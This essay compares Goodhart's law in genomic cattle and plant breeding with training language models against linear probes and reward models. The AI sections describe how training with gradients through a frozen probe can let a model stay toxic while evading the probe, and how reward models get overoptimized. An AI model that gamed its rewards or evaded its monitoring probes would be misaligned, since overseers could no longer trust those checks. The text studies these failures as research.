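# Goodhart's law in genomic selection and in training AI on its internal signals

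## Goodhart's law, genomic selection and probes: the background

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking the thing it measures once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975, and others have since applied it to school tests, public administration and machine learning. In each case, someone has a goal that is hard to observe, chooses a measurable substitute (a *proxy*), and then optimizes the proxy.

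Animal and plant breeders choose parents by a score computed from genetic markers, because they cannot observe genetic merit directly. Some AI researchers have begun to do something similar with neural networks. They compute a score from the numbers inside a language model, such as an estimate of whether the model is lying, and train the model to improve that score. Dairy breeders in the United States have selected on marker scores since 2009, over several generations of cattle. Whether their record is useful to AI developers depends on how each score can fail and on whether anything in the system adapts to the score.

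### Four ways for a proxy to fail

A *Goodhart effect* is the weakening of the link between a proxy and its goal when someone optimizes the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds. It calls the effect a collapse, though "weakening" is often enough. Scott Garrabrant had proposed the four kinds earlier, and he illustrates them all with basketball in *New paper*, his announcement on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI.

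A *regressional* effect comes from selecting noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in his twenties probably plays worse than the best player who stands 6'3". Whoever picks by height picks partly for skill and partly for everything else that makes people tall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the disappointment for the simplest case, in which the proxy $\hat{X}$ is the goal $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow a normal distribution:

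$$E[X \mid \hat{X}=\hat{x}] = E[X] + (\hat{x} - E[X] - E[Z])\,\frac{Var(X)}{Var(X)+Var(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the goal does, the fraction is one half, and a candidate who scores ten points above average is on average five points better. Regressional effects make the gain smaller than the score suggests, but under these assumptions the expected goal still rises with the proxy. One could question whether this is Goodhart's law at all, since height is as good a guide among the tall as among everyone else. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, treats regressional effects as the easiest kind to beat, because a Bayesian can discount the score. This analysis assumes normal distributions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites formal work in which the outcome depends on how thick the tail of the error is compared with the tail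 of the goal. When the error's tail is much thicker, a very high score mostly reflects a very large error.

An *extremal* effect occurs when the proxy moves outside the range in which it tracked the goal. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The rule linking proxy to goal may have been a simplification that was good enough for ordinary cases, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. Or the relationship may change past some boundary, as the one between wind speed and altitude does above a certain layer of the atmosphere. In either case, the goal can fall while the proxy keeps rising, and the original data may contain no sign of this.

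In a *causal* effect, someone acts on a thing that does not cause the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball and takes up the sport. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selection, which chooses among states of a system, from intervention, which changes how those states come about. Selection alone is enough for noise and extreme values to cause trouble, but causal effects require an intervention. In a footnote, they classify evolution as a form of selection, in which each round generates new states from those that survived the last.

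An *adversarial* effect occurs when an agent with other goals games the proxy, as when hopeful basketball players lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases in which the person in charge creates the problem by offering an incentive. In one possibly legendary story, colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them.

The adversarial kind is defined by who is involved, an agent with other goals, while the other three are defined by statistical matters: noise, range and causal structure. Manheim and Garrabrant say themselves that agents do their damage through the other mechanisms, so one failure can be both adversarial and extremal. That overlap is tolerable when the agent is a basketball player, but awkward with gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by many small corrections. Gradient descent has no goals and no awareness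 of being measured, yet it can produce a network that scores well for bad reasons, much as a cheat would. Gao and colleagues, who sorted their own training results into the four kinds, reserved "adversarial" for a model that actively manipulates the proxy, and thought their models, from the GPT-3 series, too weak to do so. They attributed what they saw mainly to noise and to leaving the familiar range. Someone who cares more about the exploitation than about intent could call the same training run adversarial, and the definitions do not settle which classification is right.

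### How genomic selection works

A breeder wants a parent with a high *true breeding value*, which is the sum of the average effects of the genes it carries. This value is what the parent passes on, but nobody can observe it. Under the older methods, breeders could evaluate an animal for a trait only after someone had recorded the trait in the animal or its offspring. To evaluate a bull for milk production, for example, they had to wait for records from his daughters.

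Genomic selection replaces the wait with a DNA test. The test reads *markers*, positions across the genome at which individuals differ. A marker can be useful without affecting the trait, because it tends to be inherited with a nearby *causal variant*, a DNA difference that does affect the trait. Geneticists call this association *linkage disequilibrium*, and it weakens over the generations.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From linear models to deep learning*, describe the procedure as a closed loop. It starts with a reference population, a set of animals with both marker readings and good measurements of the trait. From these the breeder estimates an effect for every marker, in its plainest form with the equation

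$$y_i = \mu + \sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j + e_i$$

where $y_i$ is the measurement on animal $i$, $\mu$ is the average, $x_{ij}$ records which version of marker $j$ the animal carries, $\beta_j$ is the effect of that marker, and $e_i$ is whatever remains. There are often far more markers than measured animals, in which case infinitely many sets of effects fit the data equally well, and the breeder has to add an assumption. Ridge regression assumes that all marker effects come from one distribution with the same variance, and pulls them all towards zero. Other methods, among them the one that Meuwissen, Solberg and colleagues (2009), in *A fast algorithm for BayesB type of prediction of genome-wide estimates*, set out to speed up, assume that many markers have no effect at all.

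Next come the candidates, usually young animals with marker readings and no measurements. The breeder multiplies each candidate's markers by the estimated effects and adds up the results:

$$\hat{g}_i = \sum_j x_{ij}\hat{\beta}_j$$

This sum is the *genomic breeding value*, the proxy used to rank candidates. Suppose that one marker has an estimated effect of three kilograms of milk per copy and another an effect of minus one. A calf with two copies of each gets four kilograms from these two markers, and the remaining markers are added in the same way. The top-ranking candidates become parents. When measurements on them arrive, the breeder adds these to the reference population and estimates the marker effects again.

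The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB) runs the calculation for American dairy cattle. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) reports that CDCB at the time used 78,964 markers and combined their summed effects with an older evaluation that ignores the DNA data. It has used 69,200 markers since August 2024 (CDCB, 2026). According to CDCB's *National Cooperator Database*, laboratories had genotyped 13 million animals by June 2026, and 1.98 million of those records arrived in 2025. Farmers now use bulls widely before the bulls have any milking daughters.

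Re-estimating the equation takes longer than selecting parents. Jannink (2010), in *Dynamics of long-term genomic selection*, a simulation study of barley, points out that choosing parents takes only a DNA test, while updating the equation requires growing the plants and measuring them. Breeders will therefore often select on an equation they haven't updated since the previous round.

The expected yearly gain from all this follows from the *breeder's equation*:

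$$\Delta G = \frac{i \, r \, \sigma_A}{L}$$

The selection intensity $i$ is how far the chosen parents' average score lies above the average of all candidates, in standard deviations; it is 1.755 when the breeder keeps the top tenth. *Enhancing Genetic Gain through Genomic Selection* defines the accuracy $r$ as the correlation between the breeding values and their genomic estimates. The genetic standard deviation $\sigma_A$ measures how much candidates differ in true breeding value, and the generation interval $L$ is the average age of parents when their offspring are born. A fraction $r$ of the parents' advantage in score carries over to their true breeding values. Multiplying by $\sigma_A$ converts that advantage into kilograms or dollars, and dividing by $L$ converts gain per generation into gain per year.

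A breeder can therefore make faster genetic gains with a worse proxy if it shortens the interval enough. In an invented example with $i$ at 1.755, waiting for daughters might have an accuracy of 0.9 and an interval of seven years, which gives a yearly gain of about 0.23 genetic standard deviations. A DNA test with an accuracy of 0.7 and an interval of two and a half years gives 0.49. These intervals are realistic. *Strategies of preserving genetic diversity while maximizing genetic response* reports that the interval for the sires of dairy bulls fell from about seven years to under two and a half.

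Actual gains have been similar. Wiggans and Carrillo credit genomic selection with doubling the rate of genetic progress in American dairy cattle, mainly by halving the generation interval. Net merit, an index that weights traits by their economic value, rose by 40 dollars a year among marketed Holstein bulls from 2005 through 2009 and by 85 dollars a year among those entering service since 2011. Net merit is an estimate, so these figures depend on the breeders' own evaluations, although daughters' records correct those evaluations as they come in. In France, Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* that yearly gains rose by 33 to 71 percent in three breeds and that generation intervals shortened by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

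In the breeder's equation, only $r$ links the proxy to the goal. An $r$ below one already accounts for the shortfall that noise causes. The formula does not require $r$ to stay the same between rounds of selection.

### Activations, probes and rewards

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that training adjusts. As it processes a text, it computes other numbers, called *activations*, layer by layer. The activations at a given layer and token form a vector $h$, a list that often has thousands of entries.

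A *probe* is a small classifier that reads some property from that vector. The best-studied kind is the linear probe, which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe as a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token. It has one weight for every entry of $h$, and outputs

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability that the property is present. Fitting it requires examples with labels and a *loss*, a number that says how wrong the current answers are. The logistic loss is $-\log p$ for an example that has the property and $-\log(1-p)$ for one that lacks it, so a confident mistake costs a great deal. Researchers leave the language model as it is and adjust only $w$ and $b$.

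In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B, a model with about a billion weights, reply to toxic comments, and used a separate text classifier to label each reply as toxic or not. They averaged the model's activations over each reply and fitted a probe on 500 examples. The best probe came from the twentieth of the model's 34 layers.

Such probes can be very good. They are often measured by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it; guessing gives 0.5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier results of 0.96 to 0.999 for linear probes on kinds of strategic deception that were not in the data used to fit them. But a probe is also a proxy, and the same paper shows how easily it can track the wrong property. If the model does as instructed in every fitting example, and the instructed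 answer is always true, then the labels for "true" and "what the model was supposed to say" are identical, and a probe for one is also a probe for the other. In a deceptive setting the two labels are opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the instructed answer is one minus its AUROC for truth.

To train the language model itself, a developer needs a *gradient*: for every weight in the model, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. A probe can enter this process in two quite different ways, which the essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* lists side by side. (Whether developers should do either is in dispute.)

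The developer can put the probe's score into the loss and send gradients through it. Wehner and Fritz did this with the objective

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + \lambda \, p(h)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting text and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. They kept the probe fixed throughout, which makes it a *frozen probe*; a *refitted probe* is one that researchers fit again on the changed model. For a linear probe the calculus is short. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $h$ is $p(1-p)w$, so what flows back into the model is a push against the direction $w$. The optimizer receives, at every step, the exact change in the activations that would lower the score fastest. Becoming less toxic is one way to make that change. Producing the same toxic text from activations that point elsewhere is another, and the penalty is equally satisfied by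 both.

The developer can instead use the probe's output as a *reward*. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Goodfire, a company that works on the internals of AI models, did this to reduce false statements. Its probes grade the model's corrections and retractions, and the grades serve as the reward. Gradients still adjust the model's weights, but they do not pass through the probe, so they contain nothing about $w$. Training can make a way of fooling the probe more common only if it appears in answers the model happens to produce and raises their grades.

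### Two meanings of adapting against a predictor

The worry that a system will "adapt against" a predictor runs together two things that need not occur together.

In *directed variation*, the predictor's own score shapes the new candidates. Otherwise, candidates arise independently of the score, which is only used to choose among them, as in Jannink's barley simulation. There, the 20 best-scoring of 200 candidates became parents, and the program drew the offspring's chromosomes by Mendel's rules, with crossovers placed according to the known genetic map. The score determined which plants mated but had no influence on which pieces of chromosome each seed inherited. Training a model with gradients through a probe is the opposite extreme, because the probe's weights help determine every update.

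Gao and colleagues compared two methods that lie between. They wanted to know how far one can safely optimize a reward model, a network that scores answers the way people would. Since human judgments are expensive, a large reward model stood in for the humans, and its verdicts served to train smaller ones. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and watched the score from the large one. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged language model writes $n$ answers and the best-scoring one wins. In reinforcement learning, each step alters the model that the previous step left behind, so earlier scores have already shaped the next batch of answers. With both methods the true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

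$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have drifted from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) keeps the word "overoptimization" for the falling part, where more proxy means strictly less of the goal.

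When an optimizer picks among $n$ independent answers, drift grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Measured as the square of $d$, it reaches six with 1,000 answers per question and only about ten with 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the same quantity grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Yet when Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. So directed variation lets an optimizer go further, but in that experiment it did not reduce the true score gained per unit of proxy score.

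People can also mean a *competing reward*, a second incentive that rewards keeping the unwanted property as long as the predictor misses it. Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning run had one. They trained the model to predict toxic comments, so the ordinary text loss favoured toxicity while the penalty favoured a low probe score. A model that stayed toxic without the probe detecting it would do well on both. They also ran a version without this conflict, in which the model wrote five replies to each prompt, the probe picked the least and the most toxic, and training taught the model to prefer the least toxic one. No gradients went through the probe, and nothing rewarded toxic text as such, although a penalty held the model near its starting point.

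The results differed in the expected direction. In the fine-tuning run, the share of toxic replies rose from 22 to 35 percent, compared with 38 percent without the penalty. The frozen probe also performed slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 after training without the penalty. In the preference run, toxicity fell from 23 percent to 14 or 15, and the probes used in training kept an AUROC of at least 0.977. Wehner and Fritz suspect that the gradients caused the difference, because they allow direct evasion of the features a probe uses. They may be right, but the fine-tuning run had both the gradients and the competing reward, and the preference run had neither, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. It also comes from a single training seed on a small model, and the gaps are narrow.

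## Selected animals that fall short of their predictions

Young bulls with the highest genomic breeding values usually turn out worse than predicted. In *Assessing the bias in top GPA bulls*, Sargolzaei, Chesnais and Schenkel (2012) compared predictions based on Canadian data from 2008 with the same bulls' evaluations in 2012, when they had milking daughters. They used LPI, a national index that Canadian breeders use to choose bulls. The 100 bulls with the highest predictions were predicted to average 1,957 points but averaged 1,335 in 2012. This shortfall of 622 points is close to one genetic standard deviation and about twice the average shortfall of 300 points across all 1,312 bulls.

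### Lucky errors and shrinkage

Selection alone can produce a gap like this. Suppose candidates' true breeding values have a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. If the accuracy is 0.7, the scores have a standard deviation of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A breeder keeps the top 1 percent, which is a selection intensity of about 2.67. The chosen animals' scores average 2.67 × 1.43, or about 3.8, while their true values average 2.67 × 0.7, or about 1.87. The difference is error, which averages zero across all candidates but not among the chosen animals, because an animal with a large positive error is much more likely to reach the top 1 percent.

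The breeder can correct for this by multiplying every score by 0.49, the square of the accuracy, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. The chosen animals' scores then average 1.87, the same as their true values. In this example, shrinkage removes the disappointment but doesn't change which animals become parents, because multiplying every score by the same number keeps the ranking the same. With perfect knowledge, the breeder would have chosen animals averaging 2.67, and only better data can recover the missing 0.8.

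Shrinkage does change the ranking when some candidates have more data than others. Animal breeders have long handled this with BLUP (best linear unbiased prediction), which Goddard, Wray and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating Effects and Making Predictions from Genome-Wide Marker Data*, explain with families of dairy cows. If a bull's $n$ daughters average $\bar{y}$ above the rest, his predicted effect is

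$$\hat{s} = \bar{y}\,\frac{n}{n+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the error variance divided by the variance among bulls. Say that $\lambda$ is 15. A bull whose five daughters average 400 kilograms of milk above the rest gets a prediction of 100, and one whose 60 daughters average 250 gets 200.

BLUP is "unbiased" in the sense that, among bulls with a given prediction, the true values average out at that prediction, or $E(s \mid \hat{s}) = \hat{s}$. This holds wherever the breeder sets the cut-off. A conventional estimate is unbiased if repeated tests of the same bull would average out at his true value, which is little help to a breeder who only looks at the bulls with the highest estimates.

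Estimates of marker effects have the same problem, which geneticists call the *winner's curse*. In an example from Goddard and colleagues, a marker has a true effect of 1, estimated with a standard error of 1. If researchers report the effect only when their estimate exceeds 2, the reported estimates average about 2.5. Goddard and colleagues also simulated 100,000 markers whose estimation errors had the same variance as the true effects. For the markers with the largest estimates, the conventional estimates exaggerated the effects, while the shrunken estimates were right on average.

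Animals selected using BLUP therefore should not, on average, fall short of their predictions, provided that the effects are normally distributed and the breeder knows the variances. In practice, breeders have to estimate the variances. A breeder who overestimates the genetic variance will set $\lambda$ too low and shrink the estimated effects too little.

### The slope of later performance on earlier predictions

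To check for this, breeders predict a group of animals from old data, add the newer records, and fit a line through the later evaluations plotted against the early predictions. The slope of that line is

$$b = \frac{cov(\hat{u}_{late}, \hat{u}_{early})}{var(\hat{u}_{early})}$$

The slope should be 1. A slope of 0.9 means that animals predicted to be 100 kilograms better than average turn out only 90 kilograms better, so the predictions are inflated. The unshrunken scores in the example above would have a slope of 0.49 against true values. *Semi-parametric estimates of population accuracy and bias of predictions of breeding values* (Legarra and Reverter, 2018) works out the theory behind this check. It also shows that the expected slope falls below 1 in small or closely related groups even when the method is sound, so a single low slope is weak evidence of a faulty method.

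Most measured slopes are fairly close to 1. For American Holsteins, Sargolzaei and colleagues report slopes of 0.92 for milk, 0.85 for protein and 0.98 for length of productive life, using predictions from 2007 and daughter records up to 2011. The lowest, for one measure of calving ease, was 0.73. *Genomic evaluation of carcass traits of Korean beef cattle Hanwoo* reports slopes of 0.97 to 1.06. Poultry breeders use the check too, and *Validation of single‐step GBLUP genomic predictions from threshold models* applied it to deaths among chickens. Inflation also predates DNA tests. In *Accuracy of Genomic Prediction for Milk Production Traits in Philippine Dairy Buffaloes*, the average slope was 0.84 for predictions that combined markers and pedigree, and 0.54 for predictions from pedigree alone.

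The result for the Canadian top 100 was worse than most of these figures. They were predicted to be 1,033 points above the average bull but ended up 711 points above it, 69 percent of the predicted lead. Sargolzaei and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to two errors. Before estimating marker effects, the evaluation centre reversed the shrinkage in the evaluations of older bulls, and for some of them the procedure went badly wrong. A bull named Aerostar had an evaluation of 574 kilograms of milk, based on 29,100 daughters, but entered the data at nearly 24,000. When the researchers used the ordinary evaluations instead, the average prediction fell by only about 50 points, but the shortfall among the top 100 fell from 622 to 392.

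The other error concerned Shottle, a bull whose evaluation was probably too high and who had sired 58 of the original top 100. Leaving his record out of the estimation cut the remaining shortfall from 392 to 206. In the worked example, each candidate's error was independent, but here one overrated father raised the scores of all his sons, and many of them were then selected. Predictions in other programmes are inflated for other reasons, such as reference populations that descend from preselected parents.

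Sargolzaei and colleagues concluded that checking the slope is not enough, because it assumes a straight-line relationship and because low-ranking bulls, which nobody uses, influence it as much as high-ranking ones do. They proposed also checking the average error among the top 100 bulls. It seems right to me, for any proxy, to check the cases that selection will pick.

Ranking is also hardest at the top of the list, where a proxy that has barely weakened overall can fail to distinguish the best bull from the fiftieth. In Hoard's Dairyman's *How reliable are genomic evaluations*, a Penn State University geneticist followed 2,307 Holstein bulls that had no daughters in 2014 and at least 500 by 2024. For fat yield, the early predictions accounted for 72 percent of the variation in the later evaluations, close to the 76 percent that breeders had been told to expect. Within the top tenth, they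 accounted for 24 percent, and the bull ranked third in 2014 had dropped to 790th. Most of the drop from 72 to 24 percent occurs because bulls in the top tenth have similar predictions, so errors of the same size change their order much more. If the predictions and later evaluations are normally distributed, 72 percent overall implies about 30 percent within the top tenth.

In Ireland, young bulls selected on genomic predictions were still the better choice after their predictions fell. The Irish Cattle Breeding Federation (ICBF) found that these bulls lost an average of 30.3 euros on its economic index between 2015 and 2020, while bulls already proven through Irish daughters lost 9.6, but the young bulls were still 157 euros ahead in 2020. Such drops may also be getting smaller. According to Alta Genetics' *How Stable Are Genomic Proofs* (2020), American bulls released in January 2010 had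 changed by 200 points on a leading index by April 2020, compared with 91 points for those released in December 2016. However, Alta sells bull semen, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and the newer bulls' scores had less time to change.

### Accuracy as a target

Dairy breeders can compare a forecast with the performance of daughters born later. Plant breeders more often estimate accuracy by *cross-validation*. They hide the measurements of some plants, fit the equation on the others, and correlate the predictions with the hidden measurements. In a 2025 conference talk, *Goodhardt’s law and plant breeding*, Dan Runcie applied Goodhart's law to this accuracy estimate. He was concerned that researchers had found many ways to raise it without raising genetic gain. He described his evidence, a literature survey and some simulations, as preliminary.

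Family structure is one reason selected animals can fall short of their predictions. Suppose half of the genetic variance lies between families, and an equation predicts every family's average perfectly but cannot predict differences within families. Its accuracy across the whole collection is about 0.71, but a breeder who uses it to choose among siblings gains nothing. *How Population Structure Impacts Genomic Selection Accuracy in Cross-Validation* (Werner, Gaynor and colleagues, 2020) warns that such structure, which many breeding populations have, can strongly inflate accuracies from random cross-validation.

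Accuracy can also rise because a model predicts something that plants do not inherit. Wang, Feldmann and Runcie (2025), in *Don't Benchmark Phenomic Prediction Against Genomic Prediction Accuracy*, criticized comparisons between marker scores and predictions from sensor measurements of the plants. Sensors can pick up the effects of good soil, which also raise measured yield, so the predictions can correlate better with yield without identifying better parents.

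The 2026 preprint *The use of cross-validation has overestimated the value of genomic selection* gives a fuller version of this argument. It holds that cross-validated accuracy is appropriate only when breeders use markers to screen more candidates, which is usually the least cost-effective way to increase gain. When they use markers to judge a fixed set of candidates more accurately, or to shorten the breeding cycle, cross-validated accuracy can be badly wrong. The preprint relies on mathematical expressions and simulations, and limits its claim to moderate-sized programmes. One reader objected that it sets aside a promising commercial use, in which breeders grow each variety at only some sites and use the model to predict the results at the others.

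The winner's curse can also inflate calculations of expected gain. *Assessment of genomic prediction and genetic gain in multi‑population half-sib families*, a study of a perennial grass, calculated expected gain using the highest accuracy observed among its models in the breeder's equation. The highest of several noisy accuracy estimates is likely to be too high, for the same reason that the top bull's score is.

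### Why the tail of the error matters

Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional effects unavoidable with any inexact measure. The harm they do depends on how often very large errors occur. A genomic breeding value is the sum of tens of thousands of small estimated effects, so its errors tend to be roughly normal, and stricter selection keeps raising the average true value of the selected animals. In the worked example, keeping the top 0.1 percent instead of the top 1 percent raises it from 1.87 to about 2.36.

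Suppose instead that the scores are perfect except for one candidate in a thousand, whose score is 20 points too high because of a data error. If a breeder keeps the top 1 percent, the average true value of the chosen animals is still about 2.4, since only a tenth of them are mistakes. Keeping only the top 0.1 percent selects almost nothing but mistakes, and the average true value is zero. To prevent this, the breeder would have to recognize that a score of 20 is evidence of an error and discard it, because multiplying all the scores by a constant would not help.

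Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for AI reward models. They write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error, and keep only cases in which $U$ exceeds a threshold $t$. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If $X$ is independent of $V$ and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then under some further conditions

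$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X+V \geq t] = E[V]$$

so extreme selection achieves no more than picking at random. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and $V$ has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a *strong* one, in which it does harm, and prove that the tail of the error determines which applies.

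Developers often try to limit the damage by penalizing a model for drifting from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show why this can fail. Take all the answers with rewards above $t$ and raise their combined probability to $c/t$. The average reward rises by about $c$. The drift, measured as the square of the $d$ in Gao and colleagues' formula, is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar{F}(t)}$$

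where $\bar{F}(t)$ is the original probability of a reward above $t$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the drift approaches zero as $t$ increases. The model can collect an arbitrarily large reward while behaving almost exactly as before, and almost none of that reward need reflect better answers.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to be like this. Rewards for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model roughly followed a normal distribution. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found no scores extreme enough to exploit in this way, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. A bounded reward, such as a probe's probability, also prevents the failure.

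Light tails are not enough if the error depends on the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* finds that this dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, but Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the highest scores come almost entirely from ordinary candidates. In their example, scores are exact for very good and very bad candidates and noisy for ordinary ones, with errors that average zero at every true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence also explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall under heavy optimization, because the features that mistakenly raised the reward may also have made the answers worse.

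## Linkage decay when one predictor is used for many generations

If a breeder keeps using the same marker equation on a top bull's descendants, a new kind of error builds up, separate from the lucky errors that inflated the bull's score when it was first calculated. *Measures to quantify the accuracy and the erosion* traces this loss of accuracy, also called *erosion*, to differences in gene frequencies and linkage disequilibrium between the reference population and the animals being scored. Recombination separates markers from the causal variants they stand for. The animals being scored also become more distantly related to those whose measurements went into the equation, which usually reduces accuracy more than recombination does in the first few generations.

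### How fast recombination separates a marker from a causal variant

Animals and plants carry chromosomes in pairs, one from the mother and one from the father. When they form an egg, sperm or pollen cell, the two members of a pair exchange pieces. The *recombination rate* $c$ between two positions is the chance that the cell carries the mother's DNA at one position and the father's at the other. It is close to zero for neighbouring positions and 0.5 for positions on different chromosomes. Geneticists measure distance along a chromosome in centimorgans, and over short distances one centimorgan corresponds to a $c$ of 0.01.

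Let $p_M$ be the frequency of one version of a marker, $p_Q$ the frequency of the favourable version of a causal variant, and $P_{MQ}$ the share of chromosomes that carry both. If the two were independent, $P_{MQ}$ would equal $p_M p_Q$, so the difference measures the linkage disequilibrium:

$$D = P_{MQ} - p_M p_Q$$

Under random mating, a fraction $1-c$ of the next generation's chromosomes keep the old combination, and carry both versions as often as before. In the remaining fraction $c$, the two positions come from different chromosomes, and both versions occur together only by chance, with probability $p_M p_Q$. The new share is therefore $(1-c)P_{MQ} + c\,p_M p_Q$. Subtracting $p_M p_Q$ leaves $(1-c)D$, and after $t$ generations

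$$D_t = (1-c)^t D_0$$

| Recombination rate $c$ | Left after 1 generation | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 99.95% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 0.50 (different chromosomes) | 50% | 0.1% | practically none |

Modern marker panels are dense enough that most causal variants lie very close to a marker. *Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction* (Yang, Calus and colleagues, 2025) simulates a livestock genome as 29 pairs of chromosomes, each 100 centimorgans long. If cattle chromosomes have about that length, the 69,200 markers in the American dairy evaluation are about 0.04 centimorgans apart on average. At a recombination rate $c$ of 0.0005 per generation, slightly above the rate between neighboring markers at that spacing, an association between a marker and a causal variant takes nearly 1,400 generations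 to halve.

This overstates how long the equation stays accurate. Ridge regression spreads a causal variant's effect over many markers, not just the nearest, and some are far enough away for their association with the variant to decay noticeably within ten generations. The rule also assumes a large population that mates at random, but breeders work with small populations in which mating is far from random.

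### Lost family relationships

Markers also show how animals are related. A calf can get a high score because its markers resemble those of a bull in the reference population whose daughters gave a lot of milk, even if the equation doesn't identify any causal variants. But a calf shares half its DNA with a parent, a quarter with a grandparent and an eighth with a great-grandparent, so relatedness to the reference population quickly becomes less informative over generations.

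Wolc, Arango and colleagues (2011), in *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations*, fitted a prediction equation on 777 genotyped hens from a laying line and followed its accuracy through the next five generations. Dekkers, Su and Cheng (2021), in *Predicting the accuracy of genomic predictions*, used these results to separate the accuracy due to pedigree from the accuracy that markers added. In each generation, the pedigree accuracy fell to 0.70 of its previous value, and the accuracy added by markers fell to 0.968 of its previous value. After five generations, about 17 percent of the pedigree accuracy and 85 percent of the marker accuracy remained.

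If the errors in the two parts are independent, the accuracy $r_G$ of the combined prediction depends on the family accuracy $r_A$ and the marker accuracy $r_D$ as follows:

$$r_G^2 = \frac{r_A^2 + r_D^2 - 2r_A^2 r_D^2}{1 - r_A^2 r_D^2}$$

If both parts start at 0.5, the combined accuracy is 0.63. With the hens' rates of decline, it falls to 0.56, 0.51, 0.47, 0.45 and 0.43 over the next five generations. Accuracy falls by nearly 0.08 in the first generation and only 0.02 in the fifth, although each part shrinks by a constant proportion throughout. Losing relatives would therefore be expected to cause a steep early fall that then levels off, even with no change in how selection works.

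Dekkers and colleagues also checked the 0.968 against theory. They treated the genome as a number of independent segments and assumed that a segment loses all its predictive value once recombination breaks it. They estimated 3,705 segments from the observed decline and 3,727 from a separate calculation based on the equation's accuracy. This close agreement relies on a correction factor of two that they had calibrated on simulations.

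Other researchers test how much of the accuracy comes from family relationships by keeping relatives of the test animals out of the data used for fitting. Habier, Tetens and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of genetic relationship information on genomic breeding values*, used records on 3,863 German Holstein bulls and took account of the closest relationship between the bulls used for fitting and those used for testing. The accuracy that remains among distant relatives better indicates how the equation will perform in later generations than the accuracy among sons of the reference bulls.

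### Thirty cycles with one equation

Genomic predictions lost accuracy much faster in a simulation with strong selection than in an earlier one without selection, which appeared in the 2001 paper that proposed genomic selection. Hollifield, Lourenco and colleagues (2021) recount in *Determining the stability of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values* that accuracy in the 2001 simulation fell only from 0.84 to 0.72 over five generations without new measurements. Early simulations had made breeders optimistic that accuracy would persist.

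Müller, Schopp and Melchinger (2017), in *Persistency of Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain in Synthetic Populations*, simulated 30 cycles of selection using a single prediction equation, which they fitted on 250 plants and never updated. They simulated maize populations that breeders create by crossing a limited number of parent lines, here between 2 and 32. The trait depended on 1,000 causal loci whose effects added up. In each cycle they scored 100 candidates and mated the best ten at random to produce the next 100. They ran 500 replicates of every combination of settings.

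Accuracy fell from between 0.7 and 0.8 to about 0.1 by the thirtieth cycle. The steepest drop came right after the first round of selection and was largest in populations founded by many parents. The plants kept improving, but by less and less, until the gain had almost stopped.

Recombination between causal loci and their nearest markers cannot explain a fall of this size. With 2.5 markers per centimorgan at random positions, a causal locus is on average 0.2 centimorgans from the nearest marker. By the decay rule, about 94 percent of an association over that distance remains after 30 generations.

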